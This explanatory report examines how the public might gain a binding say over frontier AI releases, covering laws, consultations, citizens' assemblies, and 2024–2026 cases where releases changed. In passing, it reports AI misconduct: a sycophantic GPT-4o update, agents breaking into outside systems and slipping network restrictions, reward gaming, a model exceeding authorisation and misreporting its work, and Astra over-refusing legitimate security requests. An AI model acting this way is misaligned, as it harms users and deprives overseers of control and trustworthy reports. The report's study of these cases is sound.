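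Under version 3.4 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, external reviewers assess whether a Risk Report has enough information and whether its reasoning is sound. They also say where they disagree and how Anthropic could reduce the risk. This gives them no say over the thresholds. They may publish harsh criticism, but Anthropic may still go ahead. A good reason to keep evaluation separate from setting thresholds is that evaluators who had written a threshold would have a stake in showing that it worked.

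Embedded evaluators could, however, do the same checks for a threshold that somebody else had set. If a public panel chose the conditions under which a developer must pause, the evaluators could tell the panel whether those conditions had been met, even when the evidence was too sensitive to publish. The panel would need a say in choosing the evaluators and a guarantee that the company could not redact their reports, but its members would not have to understand the company's training methods.

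## Laws, hearings and citizens' assemblies as routes to a binding say

No developer has given a public panel the power to make it pause, so a panel would probably need a law to get that power. The main laws on advanced AI require developers to tell the public more about their models but give people outside the company few ways to object before a release.

### What the law offers now

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. Its strictest duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that train models using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. These developers must publish their safety frameworks and, within 30 days of any material change, publish the new version and the reasons for the change. When they release a new frontier model, they must also publish a summary of their assessment of catastrophic risks and say how far outside evaluators took part. They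 can publish this summary on launch day, which leaves nobody time to comment on it before release.

Developers must also report serious safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally within 15 days, and any member of the public can report one too. But only the attorney general can sue a developer for breaking its framework. A Californian who thinks a company's threshold is too lenient has no case, because SB 53 requires the company to follow its framework but lets it decide how strict the framework is.

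New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, is similar but allows only 72 hours to report an incident. The bill that legislators passed in June 2025 would also have forbidden a large developer to release a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December on condition that legislators amend it, and the amended law has no such ban. If the ban had survived, a court might have had to decide how much risk is unreasonable.

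The EU's AI Act gives a regulator more power over releases. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models must assess and reduce "systemic" risks. The European Commission can ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and since August 2026 it has been able to fine developers that refuse. But developers do not need the Commission's approval to release a model. Article 85 lets anyone complain to a national authority about a suspected breach, and Article 89 lets companies that build products on a model complain to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises such models. Neither complaint automatically delays a release.

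The Act left many details to a Code of Practice, which developers can follow to show that they comply. Nearly 1,000 participants, including developers, academics and civil society organisations, helped to draft it between September 2024 and July 2025. They worked in four groups led by independent experts and commented on three drafts. The Commission did not recruit a random sample of Europeans. Developers also had separate workshops with the experts, which campaigners criticised as privileged access.

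Under the Code's safety chapter, each developer must define and justify the level of risk it will accept, and may go ahead with a model only if the risk is within that level. Hundreds of outsiders helped write the rule that a limit must exist, but each developer chooses its own. The AI Office receives the developer's framework and a report on each model. The public gets summaries, and only where these are necessary to assess or reduce the risks.

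### Who answers when governments ask

Governments also consult the public before settling on a policy. *Lost in Translation* (Aaronson and Moreno, 2025) compares three such consultations on AI.

| | United States | Australia | Colombia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | Models with published weights | Responsible AI | A national AI roadmap |
| Open | 20 February to 27 March 2024 | 1 June to 4 August 2023 | 29 January to 6 February 2024 |
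| Responses | 326 | 510 | 73 |
| Largest group | Individuals (74%) | Individuals (36% of published responses) | Academics (58%) |
| What followed | A report that did not show how comments had influenced it | A response that linked concerns to planned measures | A final roadmap six days later, with the same structure as the draft |

The American consultation bore most directly on release, because publishing a model's weights is irreversible. The agency in charge asked nine main questions with 52 sub-questions, and most people answered only a few. Anonymous commenters strongly favoured open models. The agency's report recommended against restricting them for now, though the agency may have reached the same conclusion without the comments.

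Australia tried hardest to reach people, holding a virtual town hall and 11 roundtables with 549 attendances in all. It released no details of who came, so outsiders cannot tell whether the events reached people who do not usually take part. Parliamentary hearings have a similar weakness, since legislators choose the witnesses and do not have to act on what they hear.

Aaronson and Moreno conclude that none of the three governments really changed its policies in response. That seems slightly harsh on Australia, where they report that officials explained how feedback had influenced the creation of a temporary expert group to design AI safeguards. This counts as uptake, even though the group lasted only until September 2024 and had no power over releases. Colombia's ministry told the researchers by email that it had incorporated public contributions, but the final roadmap did not list any changes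 that resulted from the consultation.

Aaronson and Moreno cite an OECD finding that, on average across its member countries, only 32% of people think their government would be likely to adopt opinions expressed in a public consultation.

### The White House accord and the companies' standards body

The US federal government has so far relied on companies' promises. On 29 September 2026, the heads of leading AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement to regulate themselves. The administration called it "morally binding", but no court can enforce it.

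The accord approves regular meetings at which the companies set safety standards. Companies had called antitrust law the main obstacle to working together on safety, and Austin compares the approval to a soft waiver of that law. But the Federal Trade Commission was already investigating several of the signatories. Austin argues that the administration could therefore approve the cooperation it likes and threaten to prosecute any that slows development.

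OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are also building the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA), a developer-funded body to coordinate pre-release testing and incident reports. They say they have modelled it on FINRA, the American brokerage industry's self-regulator. Austin objects that FINRA works only because a government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), oversees it, and that SAFA has no equivalent. The SEC also generally publishes FINRA's proposed rules for public comment before approving them, so if SAFA copied FINRA faithfully, the public could comment on SAFA's testing standards.

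Congress could create the missing regulator, and the November 2026 elections made this somewhat more likely. According to 80,000 Hours' *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, Democrats will have at least 250 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. A strong AI bill would need 60 Senate votes to overcome a filibuster. 80,000 Hours considers this probably achievable. Overriding President Trump's veto would take 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate, including at least 11 Republican senators. Narrower measures, such as whistleblower protection and mandatory incident reports to Congress, may attract enough support from both parties. These would give legislators more information but would not give the public a say in a release.

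### Proposals for real authority

In *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI*, Frazier (2026) proposes using the government's power as a customer. After a three-month briefing on AI, a council of 100 randomly selected Americans would serve for two years. It would choose three constitutions for AI models from candidates submitted by developers, research organisations, and members of the public who collected at least 100,000 signatures.

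The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal body, would analyse the candidate constitutions and evaluate models trained on each one, but it would have no vote. The chosen constitutions would last for two years, although the center could call the council back sooner if advances in AI made one inadequate. Developers that wanted federal contracts would have to adopt one of the three. Others could ignore the council, but Frazier expects few to give up such lucrative work, and thinks large private customers might come to prefer the same standard.

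This is one of the few proposals with a clear way to make a company comply, but it has two weaknesses as a way to give the public a say in release decisions. A model that failed to meet the standard could still go on sale to everyone except the government. The council would also select constitutions rather than write them, so if OpenAI, Anthropic and Google each submitted the document they already use, the council might pick all three and change nothing.

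A citizens' assembly inside a developer would be closer to the release decision. Democracy Without Borders describes a proposal by the political theorist Hélène Landemore and the philosopher John Tasioulas to supplement or replace OpenAI's appointed board with a citizens' assembly drawn from around the world. Replacing the board would also put ordinary citizens in charge of matters like executive pay and office leases, and there is no obvious democratic argument for giving them that control.

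A narrower council might have 60 members, chosen by lot for two years, with half replaced each year. Before each major release, it would decide only whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Members would receive the risk assessment, with only dangerous technical details removed, and comments from outside evaluators. They would have 30 days, like Anthropic's external reviewers. If they said no, the developer would have to wait unless its board overruled them on grounds fixed in advance and published its reasons. That would put the council at L2 on the Democracy Levels, and removing the board's power to overrule it would raise it to at least L3. The developer would need to write the council into its charter, because the board could abolish a council created by ordinary policy simply by changing the policy.

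The most ambitious proposal is for a global assembly on how fast the most capable systems should advance, which Landemore (2026) makes with Audrey Tang, Taiwan's cyber ambassador, in the essay *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*. Several developers say they would like to slow down but cannot do so alone. They need assurance that their rivals are slowing down too. Embedded evaluators could check this, but the companies engage them and define the risk thresholds they apply, so the evaluators' word will not reassure a rival government. The proposed assembly would reflect humanity's diversity and be independent of both developers and national governments, and its force would come from every side trusting it as a witness.

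In SayIt's *2026-09-21 BS-TBS Hōdō 1930 Interview Summary* (2026), Tang compares AI tools to means of transport, from bicycles to rockets. Tang says safe uses such as translation should speed up, and computing power meant for systems beyond our understanding should go to areas known to be safe. An assembly would need specialists to tell it which systems belong in each group.

*How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance* (Landemore, August 2026) proposes writing a global constitution for AI in three stages. First, chatbots with hundreds of millions of users would ask people what AI should do and never do, which could produce a draft within months. Smaller groups would then discuss the draft online. Finally, over several years, local and national assemblies would feed into a global one that could ratify, amend or replace the text. *Why picking citizens at random could be the best way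 to govern* (Landemore, Sorota and Tang, 2023) had already called for something similar to this last stage.

Landemore compares the force of the result to that of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which no court enforces but governments and campaigners invoke. Countries that refused to take part might lose access to joint safety research or chip supplies. Such pressure could influence governments over decades, but it would do little to stop a particular release planned for next month.

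Some of the groundwork for a binding say exists, but none of the following projects has authority over a developer. *Could a Global Citizens’ Assembly Rebalance the Nationalist AI Arms Race?* (Patel and Wilson, 2025) describes a permanent global assembly that organisers were setting up, with climate as its first subject. Citizens' Track on AI, a campaign with about 30 supporting organisations, held workshops in September 2026 to design a toolkit for community assemblies. California is running an online deliberation on how AI affects work and society, according to Noema's *AI Needs Public Feedback At Scale Before It’s Too Late*.

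### How an assembly chooses and informs its members

Organisers of citizens' assemblies usually invite a large random sample of people, then draw the members from those who accept so that the assembly resembles the population.

Suppose the organisers of a citizens' assembly send 10,000 letters and 400 people volunteer. Of them, 240 have degrees, although only 35% of adults do. Drawing 100 names at random would give an assembly with about 60 graduates. To match the adult population, the organisers instead draw 35 members from the 240 graduates and 65 from the other 160 volunteers. Each graduate who volunteered then has a 15% chance of selection, and each of the other volunteers has a 41% chance.

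This corrects for education, but not for other differences between the 4% of people who said yes and everyone else. If the volunteers are unusually worried about AI, the assembly will be too. Organisers can reduce this by asking about attitudes to AI on the reply form and balancing the draw by those answers as well. Paying members and covering childcare make it easier for busy or poorer people to accept.

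Before making recommendations, members spend several days or weekends learning, much as participants in a deliberative poll do. A good process also lets them call extra witnesses, because the organisers may have left out an important view. DemocracyNext's *Before the assembly*, a practical guide, recommends that members anonymously evaluate the process, including the quantity and diversity of the information, the time for learning and the facilitators' independence. If the assembly concerned an AI release, these evaluations could reveal whether a developer had dominated the briefing.

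According to the guide, the most important task is making sure the assembly will influence public decisions. For an AI release, that means deciding before the first meeting who must respond to the recommendations, by when, and what happens if they refuse.

### Should lay people decide?

*What an AI citizens assembly should and should not decide*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, proposes dividing decisions among assemblies, specialists and officials to address the worry that ordinary people do not understand AI well enough. It argues that assemblies are very well suited to deciding what a society values and how much risk it will bear, and to reviewing afterwards whether institutions acted legitimately. Specialists would diagnose technical incidents. In an emergency, officials would act quickly within limits that an assembly had set beforehand.

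This division is sensible but harder to maintain than the post suggests, because risk estimates also contain value judgements. An assembly would therefore need to see the range of estimates and hear why the experts disagree.

Some test results would be too dangerous to share in full with all 100 members of a citizens' assembly, such as those for a model that can help someone make a virus. To decide whether to accept the risk, members need to know how many people could die, how likely this is and how confident the evaluators are, none of which reveals how to make the virus. Reviewing a decision afterwards is harder, because a company could redact evidence that it acted badly. A few members, chosen by lot and bound to secrecy, could read the full evidence and tell the others whether the company's summary was fair.

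Supporters of assemblies disagree about speed. Landemore thinks a worldwide, in-person process would be best but may take more time than we have, so she would start with chatbots. DemocracyNext's *AI governance* suggests that making room for deliberation may slow things down "just enough" to reach legitimate and safe decisions. A blog post, *Leaping Beyond the Intelligence Curse*, claims that randomly selected panels can reconvene fast enough to keep up with technology. That is more plausible for a standing council like Frazier's, whose members would finish their basic training before their term began. Developers might also accept a month's wait, since Anthropic has chosen to delay training a model for longer than that.

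The same blog post argues that random selection protects against capture by special interests. It does help, because a lobbyist cannot know who will be chosen and members have no election campaign to finance. But anyone who controls the briefing can influence every member at once. Frazier would have experts from government and industry compile the training materials, which would give the companies a chance to influence members. In Landemore's first stage, the companies' own chatbots would question the public and draft the result. She acknowledges the problem, citing an investigation by *The Economist* of 25 leading models, which found that their answers often reflect more extreme values than those of the average person in the 88 countries used for comparison. She suggests having several models debate the draft, so that there is a record of their disagreements, and then having people correct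 it, though a handful of companies would still control the models.

Another criticism is that citizens' assemblies are temporary. Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI and democratic publics* argues that research on AI and democracy concentrates too much on random selection and deliberation, and should look instead at enduring publics and how they shape collective behaviour. These would presumably include parties, unions and protest movements, which can still be there a year later to complain if a government shelves an assembly's report. One lesson the Carnegie Endowment (2023) draws from a global climate assembly is that institutions will not carry out citizens' proposals without outside pressure. Giving an assembly legal force would make it less dependent on such pressure, but somebody would still have to get the law passed.

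An American assembly cannot bind a Chinese developer, and a model released in one country can do harm in another. Landemore and Tang argue that the race between countries is what game theory calls a "stag hunt", in which everyone does best by cooperating but will cooperate only if they trust the others to. The table gives invented scores for one country.

| | Rival slows down | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
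| This country slows down | 4 | 0 |
| This country races | 3 | 2 |

If the country thinks its rival will slow down with probability p, slowing down is worth 4p on average and racing is worth 3p + 2(1 − p), which equals 2 + p. So slowing down is better if p is above two thirds. A witness that both sides trust could raise p above two thirds without forcing anyone to do anything.

The argument depends on the table's value of 3 for winning the race alone. If a government values that outcome at 5 instead, racing is worth 2 + 3p, which is more than 4p however much it trusts its rival. An assembly that verified the rival's good behaviour would then make no difference. *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* (Hendrix, 2026) quotes President Trump's remark that "whoever wins AI, wins", which suggests that he sees the race this way. Landemore and Tang would answer that a temporary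 lead is worth little if it might ruin everyone, including the leader.

Voters could change those scores by penalizing a government for racing. In the five national polls that Hendrix compares, between 55% and 77% of American adults said AI was moving too fast or should slow down, and a respected assembly might turn that general unease into a specific demand. But China's leaders do not face competitive elections, so an assembly would find it much harder to put the same pressure on them.

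## User votes, public outcry and safety halts: what has altered releases

No citizens' assembly has authority over an AI developer, but developers have withdrawn, delayed or restricted several products since 2024, sometimes after users complained and sometimes after their own tests went badly.

### Votes on unreleased models

LMArena, formerly called Chatbot Arena, is a website where anyone can type a question, read answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The site turns the votes into scores with the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method that estimates each competitor's strength from its wins and losses and the strength of its opponents. On the usual scale, a model that leads another by 38 points should win about 55% of the votes between them.

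Some of the unnamed models are unreleased. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined records of two million contests and found that the site let certain developers enter many private variants at once and publish only the best result. Between January and March 2025, Meta had 27 private variants on the main leaderboard, shortly before it released Llama 4, and Google had ten. Academic laboratories had none, which led the researchers to suspect that only some developers knew about the option.

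Choosing the best of many scores gives a developer an advantage even when the variants are identical, because luck affects each score. To test this, the researchers entered two identical copies of one model, which scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. Two slightly different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them. The identical copies' scores had margins of error of about 20 points, or a standard error of about 10. With that much noise, the best of 27 identical variants would score, on average, about 20 points above its true score.

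Votes can also become training material, and a model can learn to please voters without improving much in other ways. Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI and Google each received about a fifth of the site's data. When they trained a model on a mixture containing 70% site data, its win rate on a test resembling the leaderboard rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, but it improved little on other tasks.

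Several of the researchers disclose that they work at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard. LMArena's organisers replied that they invited every developer to submit models and that it was not unfair if some chose to test more than others. This reply answers part of the complaint about access but does not justify letting a developer hide its worse scores.

A developer often finishes training with several candidates, each better at different things. Singh and colleagues think a clear lead on the leaderboard can influence which one is released, which would give anonymous voters a real say in the version everyone else gets. But the researchers could not see the private scores, so they could not show that votes had decided any particular launch. The winning variant may also not be the one released. Meta's Llama 4 entry on the public leaderboard was an experimental version tuned for conversation,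 different from the one people could download.

LMArena only partly passes the first step of the five-step test of influence, because it asks people which answer they prefer, not whether a model should be released. Private testing fails the second step whenever a developer withholds the results. Outsiders then cannot check whether the votes changed anything.

### The update that users liked too much

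User approval was the deciding factor in one release, which OpenAI later regretted. In April 2025 the company updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and made it sycophantic. The model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes in unusual detail how the update passed the company's checks.

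Before launch, OpenAI gave the update to a small number of users in an A/B test, which compares how people respond to two versions. It looked at their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, their preferences between answers and how much they used the product. These results were good, as were those of most automated tests. Some of the company's expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy that could have confirmed their impression. It launched the update despite their doubts because users liked it.

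The A/B test was a weak check because OpenAI had trained the update partly on the same kind of signal, using thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as an additional reward. OpenAI later concluded that such ratings can favour agreeable answers. A model trained to earn approval will probably do well in a test that measures approval, whether or not it is good for people.

A small trial can also miss rare but serious harm. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. If an update seriously harmed one user in 10,000, it would harm 50,000 people. A trial with 10,000 participants would include only one such person on average, and that person's experience would not visibly change the overall rating.

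OpenAI finished rolling out the update on Friday 25 April. By Sunday, staff had concluded from early usage, internal signals and user feedback that something was wrong. That night they changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the flattery, and on Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

The withdrawal passes the fourth step of the test, and OpenAI's public explanation partly meets the third. Whether the withdrawal passes the fifth is less clear. Users had spent the weekend posting examples of absurd flattery, and OpenAI lists their feedback among its reasons, but staff were also watching the model's behaviour and might have withdrawn it anyway. The complaints probably made them act faster. There is stronger evidence that users affected the original launch, since OpenAI says it went ahead because they liked the update. But nobody had asked those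 users whether the company should release it, and they judged it by the answers they received, without being told what the testers suspected.

Afterwards OpenAI promised to treat issues such as deception, unreliability and personality as possible grounds for blocking a launch, even when A/B tests looked good. It also planned to run an extra trial before some launches for users who wanted to give direct feedback. Those volunteers could describe a problem in words instead of just giving a thumbs-down, but they would be even less representative than the users in an A/B test.

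### Recall: criticism before the launch date

In May 2024 Microsoft announced Recall, a Windows feature that regularly saves screenshots so that users can search what they have seen. Microsoft planned to launch it on new laptops on 18 June. Security researchers examined early versions and showed that malicious software could easily copy the stored record, which might include passwords and private messages.

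On 7 June Microsoft announced that Recall would be off unless the user turned it on, and that the company would add encryption and stronger identity checks. Six days later Microsoft dropped Recall from the launch and said volunteer testers would get it first. Most owners of the new laptops could not use it until April 2025.

Microsoft had published its plan, so outsiders could see that the company changed both the design and the date within a month of the announcement. It had no sales of the feature to lose yet, but bad publicity could have hurt laptop sales. Britain's privacy regulator had asked the company for information but had not ordered it to do anything.

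Microsoft was also under pressure from Congress. On the day it postponed Recall, its president was testifying before a House committee about the company's earlier security failures, which gave it a strong reason to avoid another. Outside criticism was probably decisive in making the default safer, but the delay may also have depended on the hearing. Ordinary users could say that they found the feature creepy, but much of the useful criticism came from technically skilled researchers outside Microsoft, who could show exactly how someone might steal the data.

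### GPT-4o: a reversal for paying customers

When OpenAI launched GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Many users objected. Some had built their work around the older model, and others compared losing it to losing a friend. Within about a day, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that paying subscribers would be able to choose GPT-4o again.

No regulator had asked OpenAI to bring the model back. The protesters were also customers who could cancel their subscriptions, so public pressure and the fear of lost revenue cannot really be separated. OpenAI brought the model back only for subscribers, which suggests that revenue mattered, although running an old model for free users would also have cost more. Users' objections were very probably decisive, because OpenAI reversed its decision so soon after carrying it out.

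OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, six months after user protests had led it to restore the model. When it announced the retirement in January, it said that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day and that it had improved its newer models. That 0.1% was probably hundreds of thousands of people, and some of them protested again, but OpenAI went ahead. By then several families had sued the company, alleging that GPT-4o had contributed to relatives' deaths. OpenAI did not cite the lawsuits as a reason for the retirement.

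The people who wanted to keep GPT-4o were those who had enjoyed it most. People who had been harmed by their attachment to it, or who worried about a relative, were less likely to join a campaign for its return. An outcry can therefore push a developer to keep a riskier product available. OpenAI's consultation on the Model Spec similarly produced requests for looser rules.

### Grok: complaints backed by regulators

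Around the start of 2026, users of the social network X asked xAI's chatbot Grok to edit photographs of real women, and in some cases children, into sexualised images. Grok posted many of the results in public. Victims, campaigners and politicians in several countries demanded that xAI, which owned X, stop the practice.

The company first responded on 9 January by limiting image generation and editing through Grok on X to paying subscribers. This reduced the number of people who could make such images, but it also made doing so a paid feature. Over the next two days Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok. On 12 January Ofcom, the British communications regulator, opened an investigation that could lead to a fine of up to 10% of worldwide revenue. On 14 January X said it would prevent Grok from editing images of real people to put them in revealing clothing, including for subscribers.

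Given the order of events, pressure from regulators best explains the stronger restriction. A week of public anger and early warnings from governments had produced only a partial measure that cost the company little. The much stricter one followed within days of the first national blocks and the Ofcom investigation. But the regulators were responding to complaints from victims and the public, so the outcry did matter, mainly through institutions that could punish the company. The change passes the fourth step of the test, but the record does not show that public complaints would have been enough without those institutions.

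### The pauses of summer 2026

The summer's halts began after AI agents broke into computer systems. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. In this form of training, a model tries things and receives rewards for success. OpenAI also delayed its largest planned reinforcement learning run until 28 August. It stressed that this was ["not a pause on all research, training, or customer-facing products"](OpenAI).

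OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) attributes the slowdown to the Hugging Face break-in and to early evidence that Astra might reach the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. In another statement, OpenAI says the pause fulfills its own commitment to slow or stop work that it cannot make safe enough.

Anthropic announced its own pauses at the end of August. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes them to incidents in which Claude models took unauthorised actions on real computer systems during security tests. The company stopped external cybersecurity evaluations of unreleased models, briefly stopped its internal ones, and paused the riskier parts of reinforcement learning for several weeks. A training pause need not delay a finished product, and Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 the day after the announcement.

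Some people in the industry credited a staff letter for the pause. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, reports that more than 1,100 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta signed "Pacing the Frontier", a letter asking the US government to help build a way to slow AI development if necessary. OpenAI's August statement on the pause does not mention the letter, and Anthropic's post mentions it only when discussing coordination across the industry.

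The break-ins are a better explanation than the letter, because they prompted it and gave the companies their own reason to stop. The signatories also included Anthropic's chief executive and OpenAI's chief scientist, who could make their views known inside their companies without a letter. Even if the letter helped, it would not count as public input, because its signatories worked for the developers.

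Anthropic had also interrupted its work before any outcry. In February it discarded three days of training on a model that had begun to game its rewards. In April it stopped changing its training environments for about a month, and found problems in more than 10% of them. These interruptions make it more believable that the company would have paused in the summer without public pressure.

### Limited access to Astra

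On 7 August OpenAI said that it could not rule out Critical capabilities in its Astra model and would slow the model's development, as its Preparedness Framework required, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). A White House official told Axios that OpenAI had informed the administration voluntarily.

An OpenAI spokesperson quoted in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra model’s advanced cyber features* (Forlini, 2026) said Astra's release was weeks late, partly because of the pause after the break-in and partly because of extra safety work. OpenAI initially gave full access to Astra's cybersecurity skills only to a small group that included the US government and organisations that protect critical infrastructure. It declined to name the organisations.

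This decision disadvantaged people outside the group. OpenAI admitted that Astra might refuse legitimate requests to find and repair security flaws. Hugging Face had the same problem in July, when Anthropic's models refused to help it fight the attack. It used an open-source Chinese model instead. OpenAI also has a commercial interest in the outcome, because it regards AI for cyber defence as an important source of revenue.

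The choice of who should get the strongest defensive tools first depends partly on values. A small hospital might have a better claim to early access than a large bank that can afford its own security team. OpenAI's announcement describes testing and safeguards but no public consultation on access, so the case fails the first step of the test even though the release changed.

### The September pause and the shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

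OpenAI paused training again in September, though public pressure probably mattered less than the timing suggested. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed U.S. government sites* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that the decision came hours after the company disclosed on 25 September that its agents had behaved unexpectedly on federal websites. Lawmakers and technology experts were already calling for a slowdown, while President Trump said that the country would not be "putting on brakes".

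OpenAI's later account suggests that the pause began earlier. In a statement reproduced in The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, the company says training resumed on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began. The pause would therefore have begun around 20 September, when an agent in training got through a gap in its network restrictions and reached a public chatbot. If that date is right, the reaction to the disclosure on 25 September cannot have caused the pause, although criticism since July may have made staff quicker to order it.

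Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that monitors raised the alarm after 15 minutes and that staff stopped the agent's run about two and a half hours later. Under the procedures that Fortune (2026) described in August, staff were supposed to pause a run if they could not establish within 30 minutes that an alert was false.

The public learned of the restart only on 23 October, three weeks after it happened, so outsiders who thought it was too soon had no chance to say so beforehand. Earlier in the year, the evaluators METR and Redwood Research had found weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems during a pilot review. OpenAI told them it had fixed the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

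In late September OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. The model was better than its predecessor at finishing difficult tasks, but it sometimes went beyond what the user had authorised and misreported what it had done. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar" on these points (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). The company planned to investigate the cause and keep refining the underlying model, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*.

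Jain attributed the decision to internal tests and did not credit the public. The public may still have influenced it indirectly, through the sycophancy case. After users complained in 2025, OpenAI promised to let evidence of deception block a launch even if other results were good, and 17 months later it held back a capable model partly because of deception. Jain did not cite that promise in the reported remarks.

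Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee quoted by Nolan, welcomed the summer pauses but called for "predictable, verifiable pacing" in place of ad hoc decisions. A company that pauses voluntarily can also resume when its reasons for pausing seem less pressing.

### Why successes cannot show how often pressure fails

"Formal authority" in the table means the power to make the developer change course.

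| Case | Source of pressure | Timing | Formal authority | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private leaderboard tests, 2025 | Votes by anonymous users | Before release | None | Possibly which variant a developer launched |
| GPT-4o update, April 2025 | Users' approval, then complaints and staff monitoring | Before launch, then within days of it | OpenAI's management; none for users | OpenAI launched the update, then withdrew it |
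| Recall, 2024 | Security researchers and users, with questions from a regulator and Congress | Before launch | Regulators could investigate, but none had ordered a change | Off by default; wider release delayed by about ten months |
| Return of GPT-4o, August 2025 | Users, especially subscribers | Within about a day of its removal | None | Subscribers got it back until February 2026 |
| Grok image editing, January 2026 | Victims, the public and governments | After release | Regulators could impose fines or seek blocks | Limited to subscribers, then barred from sexualised edits of real people |
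| GPT-6 Astra, August and September 2026 | Internal tests and the Hugging Face break-in | Before release | OpenAI's management, under its own framework | Release delayed by weeks; advanced cyber access limited |
| OpenAI's training pauses, 2026 | Security incidents and internal tests | During development | OpenAI's management | Pauses of two weeks and 11 days |
| Anthropic's pauses, summer 2026 | Security incidents | During testing and training | Anthropic's management | Some work stopped for several weeks |
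| GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | Internal tests | Before release | OpenAI's management | October release cancelled |

In all of these cases, something changed or may have changed, so they cannot show how often public pressure works. If five campaigns had each led a developer to change a release, the list of those changes would look the same whether there had been ten campaigns in total or 1,000, but the success rate would be 50% with ten and 0.5% with 1,000.

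Failed campaigns are harder to find because developers seldom comment on the ones they ignore. A well-known example is the Future of Life Institute's open letter of March 2023, which asked laboratories to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. More than 30,000 people signed it, but no leading developer announced a pause in response. Most unsuccessful complaints get far less attention.

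Public pressure can also succeed without outsiders knowing, as when a developer drops a feature before announcing it because staff expect an outcry. Companies' published reasons are incomplete evidence too, since a company may credit its own tests to look responsible or its users to look responsive. OpenAI's explanation does not mention the staff letter, so there is only weak evidence that the letter had no effect.

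A researcher could get a better estimate by listing campaigns before knowing how they turned out. The list might include every petition with more than 10,000 signatures that objected to an AI release announced in a given year. For each one, the researcher would save the developer's original plan and check six months later whether it had changed. The researcher would also track releases that attracted no petition for comparison, since developers often miss launch dates for ordinary reasons.

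If developers delayed 20 of 100 releases that drew petitions and 15 of 100 that didn't, the petitions might account for about five of the 20 delays. Even that estimate would be uncertain, because people are more likely to protest against risky products, which developers may be more likely to delay anyway.

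## Public decisions on releasing other technologies

Lay people had a defined role in decisions about some other risky technologies before anyone used them, unlike the people who complained about Recall and GPT-4o, who had no formal part in either decision. The records are often good enough to check what difference lay people made.

### A citizens' board on genetic research

In 1976 Harvard planned a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, for recombinant DNA research, which joins genetic material from different organisms. Critics feared that altered bacteria would escape. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), a federal agency, had just published guidelines that graded laboratories from P1 to P4 by how well they contained organisms. Science for the People's *Current Opinion* reports that the city council voted 5–4 for a three-month moratorium on experiments that needed the two strictest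 grades, P3 and P4. The council later extended the moratorium by three months.

The council also asked for a review board. In an August letter in the records of the City of Cambridge (1976), the city manager, James Sullivan, explained how he had chosen its members. He rejected a mixture of supporters and opponents because he thought each side would try to win over the neutral members. He also rejected a panel of scientists, because scientists were disputing the hazards and he thought few of them had an open mind. He picked residents "from different walks of life", including a structural engineer, a former mayor, a nurse and the secretary of a hospital's board. The city's health commissioner chaired the group and another member was an infectious disease doctor, so it wasn't entirely lay.

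The board could only advise. Its task was to consider whether P3 research might harm public health in the city. It could hire consultants if Sullivan agreed, and ask Harvard and MIT for laboratory plans and reports from their safety committees. Sullivan gave it two months, but it took more than four. According to The Harvard Crimson's *Testing ‘God’s Law’*, members heard 75 hours of testimony from at least 35 people and deliberated for 25 hours. They unanimously recommended allowing the research under rules slightly stricter than the federal ones.

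The council wrote those rules into law in February 1977. Under the City of Cambridge's *Ordinance for the Use of Recombinant DNA Molecule Technology* (1977), laboratories had to:

- use specially weakened bacteria in P3 experiments
- test the resulting organisms for resistance to common antibiotics
- try to monitor whether organisms survived in laboratory workers, including in their intestines
- include a community representative, approved by the city, on their safety committees

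The ordinance also banned the most hazardous experiments and created a city committee to oversee the rest. Violators faced fines of $200 a day and possible closure.

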